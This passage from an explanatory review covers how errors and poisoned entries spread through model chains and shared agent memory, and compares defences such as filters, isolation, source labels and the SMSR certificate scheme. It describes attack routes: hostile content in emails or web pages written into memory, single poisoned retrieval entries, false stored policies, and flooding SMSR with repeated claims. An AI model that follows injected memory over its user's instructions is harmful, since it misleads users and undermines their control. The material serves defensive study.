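or 0.1 degrees after 100 generations. No generation leans in any particular direction. If all 100 models had learned from the lake itself, averaging their estimates would have reduced the error to 0.001 degrees. In a chain the same small errors accumulate instead.

Models that learn from one teacher have a related problem because they all inherit its errors. If nine students each learn from their own set of 10,000 synthetic readings, averaging their estimates removes most of the error that each student added but leaves the teacher's error of 0.01 degrees, which a vote among the students cannot reveal either.

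Errors that lean one way build up faster, unless fresh data hold them back. Suppose every generation adds a bias b in the same direction, such as a habit of expressing claims too confidently. If a share w of each model's training data comes from the previous model and the rest is fresh and correct, the bias B changes from one generation to the next according to

new B = w · old B + b.

If each generation adds a bias b and a fraction w of the data is synthetic, the total bias settles at b/(1 − w). With half of the data synthetic, the final bias is twice what one generation adds, and with 90% synthetic it is ten times as much. If all the data are synthetic, the bias grows by b every generation without limit.

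This calculation treats what a model learns as an average of its training data, which is too optimistic for rare content. If a phrase never appears in the fresh text, the next model learns about it only from the previous model, so w is effectively 1 for that phrase even when w is small overall. A nonsense term or a planted trigger could then pass from each model to the next while their average quality stays high.

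### How a note loses its source

Agents can pass errors to one another through a shared memory, without any training. Lin and colleagues divide the life of a memory entry into six phases: an agent writes it, stores it, retrieves it, acts on it, shares it, and forgets it or restores an earlier version. Information about where the entry came from can be lost early in this process.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent comes to write a memory entry. Some text may explicitly tell it to remember something. It may have standing instructions to save whatever seems relevant. It may condense a long conversation when it is running out of room. Or it may turn a task it has just finished into a reusable procedure, often called a *skill*. In every case the model reads the user's words, web pages and tool output as one sequence of tokens,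 and it can't reliably tell which part came from whom. Instructions for condensing a conversation usually don't ask it to keep trusted and untrusted material apart.

During storage, software merges related entries and distils them into general lessons. Lin and colleagues warn that this can give a bad entry more authority, because an agent may give a lesson more weight than the single remark behind it. Errors can arise even when every entry is valid. In one experiment they cite, changing the order in which an agent combined its experiences could change its later behaviour.

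An agent retrieves only the few entries closest in meaning to the current question. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) cites an attack that succeeded 62% of the time with one poisoned entry in a database of 23,000. A retrieved entry becomes part of the agent's background information and can strongly influence what the agent does. Lin and colleagues describe tests in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instructions about which tools to use.

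*Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents use the same store, corrupt entries can spread faster than any one agent's safety checks can contain them, because each agent trusts the store. Once an entry has spread, an agent may have no way to find out whether it began as a user's decision, a guess or a sentence on a stranger's website.

### Summaries that pass inspection

Checking each entry before storing it may miss influence that remains after the obvious signs have gone. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, simulated 200 matched pairs of online discussions. The discussions in each pair differed only in whether the first agent to reply was instructed to be hostile or constructive. The agents that followed had neutral instructions and saw a running summary of the discussion and the message they were answering. A standard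 classifier scored each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the limit for acceptable text.

Every summary passed, with an average score of 0.085 after a hostile start and 0.0007 after a constructive one. Yet later messages averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. If a polite, truthful summary mentions that the discussion had become heated, an agent that reads it may write a heated reply.

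Some of the effect came from the messages that agents were answering. When agents saw only the summary, the difference in toxicity was 0.097 instead of 0.140. The effect also depended heavily on the model. These figures are for GPT-4o mini. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the difference was only about 0.015 before any defence. Wang and colleagues describe their results as evidence of a mechanism, not a measure of how common the problem is in real systems.

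Cleaning worked much better before summarisation than after it. Rewriting unsafe summaries after the agent had produced them left a difference of 0.086. Cleaning hostile messages before they entered the record and were summarised reduced the difference to less than 0.001. This comparison slightly favours early cleaning, which also removed hostile wording from the messages that later agents read directly. Still, most of the evidence is already missing from finished summaries, which limits a filter that examines only those.

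The researchers told the first agent to be hostile, but an irritable user with no plan to influence anyone could have written the same messages.

### Accidents and attacks compared

In the accidental contamination that Yang and colleagues produced, a user could leave behind a special meaning for a word, as in the note about "last year", or a rule for handling data, or a way of working. In one case, an agent counting people's messages skipped any that contained links, explaining that these were usually automated, and the user approved. When someone else later asked for a ranking by total messages, the agent again skipped messages with links and got the ranking wrong. In one of the two hospital datasets, 98% of the failures were confident wrong answers, which a user would have no reason to question.

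Dash and colleagues tested deliberate attacks on two agent systems, OpenClaw and Hermes, using 3,240 test cases. The attackers could not access the memory directly, so they had to place their content in documents, emails or web pages that the agent would read. On average, 34% of the attempts on OpenClaw and 67% of those on Hermes got the intended content into memory. Of the entries that got in, 17% on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes affected the agent in a later session. The overall success rates were about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw has to search for an entry before using it.

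The fairest comparison with accidents starts once the entry is in memory, because Yang and colleagues always started at that point. Sharma's tests did too, with false company policies in an agent's store.

| Test | Content of the entry | Later runs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Sensible conventions of another user | 57–71% |
| Dash and colleagues, OpenClaw | Attacker's content | 17% |
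| Dash and colleagues, Hermes | Attacker's content | 65% |
| Sharma, no defence | False policies | 93–100% |

The tests used different models, tasks and ways of choosing the later question, and Dash and colleagues left out stores shared by several users, so the results can't show whether accidents or attacks do more harm in practice. But they do show that an honest note relevant to the question can mislead an agent as often as some deliberate ones. The difference between the two agents Dash and colleagues tested is also larger than any consistent difference between honest and hostile entries in the table.

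### Defences that do not depend on intent

Many defences look for signs of an attack, such as hidden instructions. Dash and colleagues tested four of these and found that the best one caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns such as explicit commands, but only 43% of those that looked like ordinary facts or past experience. It also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. Retraining or adapting the detectors for poisoned memories did not solve the problem. An honest mistake contains no hidden command either, so these detectors have even less to find.

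Sharma argues that no filter that examines only an entry's content can guarantee protection, because an attacker can always write a fluent, relevant statement that is false. The proof does not fully establish this, since a filter that rejected everything would be safe, though useless. The underlying point is still sound, because a filter that would admit a true notice that expenses above $10,000 need approval has no basis in the wording for rejecting a false one that says $50,000.

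Yang and colleagues tried removing local conventions from interactions before storing them. A language model rewrote each interaction, keeping the task and the facts but dropping preferences and special definitions. In a shared chat, this reduced contamination from 57% to 6%. In the two hospital datasets, contamination fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The memory there also held program code from earlier answers, and the convention often remained in the code after the model had removed it from the text.

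Isolation avoids the problem by giving each user a separate store, or by checking who owns an entry before letting the agent read it. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which each method stopped an agent from revealing one user's entries to another. Isolation would also have protected User C from User B's definition of "last year", but it gives up the benefits of a shared memory, including corrections that everyone could use.

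A less restrictive approach is to share entries but label them with their source. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), the labels showed which user each preference came from, and agents were told to treat other users' preferences only as weak hints. Agents still sometimes applied them, for example by following another user's naming rule in code and breaking the rule of the person they were serving. Labeling the source is therefore not enough if the model can ignore it. *Always-On Agents* recommends a stricter rule, that sharing an entry must never widen the range of situations it applies to. Software outside the model would have to enforce this rule, and someone would first have to record the range correctly.

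### What a certificate for memory guarantees

Sharma's system, SMSR, combines signatures with a limit on the influence of any single entry. The server signs everything that agents store through the normal route and ignores entries without a valid signature. Signing stopped every attack in which someone wrote directly to the database, but not attacks in which a legitimate user stored a false policy, because the server signed those entries too.

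For signed entries, SMSR works in four steps:

1. Retrieve the 20 signed entries most relevant to the question.
2. Pick five of them at random and have the model answer using only those.
3. Repeat this until there are five answers, with a new random choice each time.
4. Have a second model judge each answer as correct, malicious or neither, and return an answer with the most common verdict.

If one of the 20 entries is bad, each run has a 5/20, or 25%, chance of including it. In the worst case every run that includes the bad entry gives the attacker's answer, so the attacker wins if at least three of the five runs include it. The probability of that is

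10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ = 10.4%.

This is the certified limit, and in 450 trials the attacker succeeded 8.0% of the time. In another test, the attacker used only ordinary questions to make the agent write the false entry itself, and SMSR reduced the attacker's success rate from 65% to 5%.

The guarantee weakens quickly as bad entries are added. With two among the 20, the limit is 40.2%, and with three it is 68.4%. An attacker who can store many versions of the same claim therefore defeats the scheme, unless something else caps how many entries each user can contribute. A store with few entries is also harder to protect. When Sharma's agent had ten genuine entries and one false one, the limit was 41.5% and the attacker succeeded 38% of the time.

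The certificate depends on the judge as well. Sharma's scenarios had a known correct answer and a known malicious one. An organisation whose only record of its expense policy is the agent's memory would find it much harder to identify malicious answers. The proof also assumes that an attacker needs three votes out of five. With three possible verdicts, two malicious votes can tie with two correct ones, so the system must not settle such ties in the attacker's favour.

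The defence has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. Each question takes five runs of the model and five judgements, and the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%. Because the scheme chooses entries at random, it limits the influence of a lone true entry as well as a lone false one, much as robust rules discard the hospital with rare patients. If only one of the 20 entries contains the answer to an unusual question, at least three of the five runs will include it only 10.4% of the time.

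Sharma compared SMSR with a simpler defence that has no certificate. The simpler defence asks the model the same question with and without the memory and, if the answers differ, uses the answer given without it. Attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time. But the tests used an invented company that the model knew nothing about, so a true policy stored in memory would probably also have changed the answer and been ignored. A defence can easily achieve a low attack rate by ignoring memory, so comparisons of such defences should report how much correct information each one discards.

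### Removing what a bad note left behind

Deleting a bad entry may not undo its effects. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent kept learning new skills from the results of old ones. Deleting the harmful skills it had started from recovered little of the lost performance. Deleting everything the agent had derived from them recovered more, but not all of it. To find those derived skills, the agent needs a record of what it derived from what, whether the original skill was a mistake or an attack.

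Such a record can also cause the loss of much good memory. LinEra, a system discussed by Lin and colleagues, records every source that was visible when an agent wrote a summary, and makes the summary unreadable if someone deletes one of those sources. In tests on ten long conversations, deleting 1% of the turns erased 73% of the derived memories when each summary covered a whole session, and the agent's score for answering questions from memory fell from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100. When each summary covered only four turns, the same deletion erased 3.8% of the memories, and the score fell from 31.8 to 30.7.
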